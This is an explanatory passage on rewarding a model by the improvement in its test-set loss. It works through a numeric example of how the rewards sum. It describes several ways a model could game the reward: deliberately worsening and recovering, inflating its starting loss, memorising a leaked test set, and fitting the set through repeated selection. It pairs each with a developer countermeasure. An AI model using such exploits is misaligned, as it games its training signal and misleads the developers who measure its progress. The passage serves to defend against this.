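When the rewards are added up, every loss between the first and the last cancels, however many rounds there are. Suppose the losses are 1.00, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.85. The rewards are 0.10, −0.05 and 0.10, which add up to 0.15, the overall improvement. The negative reward is essential because, without it, the total would be 0.20, and a model could collect unlimited reward by repeatedly getting worse and recovering.

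The total still depends on the starting loss, so a model that can inflate that loss will receive more reward. The developer has to measure the starting loss before the model has any reason or opportunity to distort it.

If the test set leaks, the rewards still add up correctly, but they no longer measure general improvement. A model that memorises the whole set can reach zero loss and get the maximum reward without learning to predict anything else. Even a small leak matters, because at a loss of 0.99, memorising a typical tenth of the tokens lowers the average by about 0.10, more than OpenAI's loss fell between 2022 and early 2026.

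Information about the set can also leak through the rewards. If a model tries thousands of small changes and keeps those that score best, some will fit the particular passages in the set by chance. A developer can reduce this by scoring less often and replacing the set from time to time. After replacing it, the developer needs to measure the current model's loss on the new set before the next round, because otherwise a switch to easier text would count as progress.
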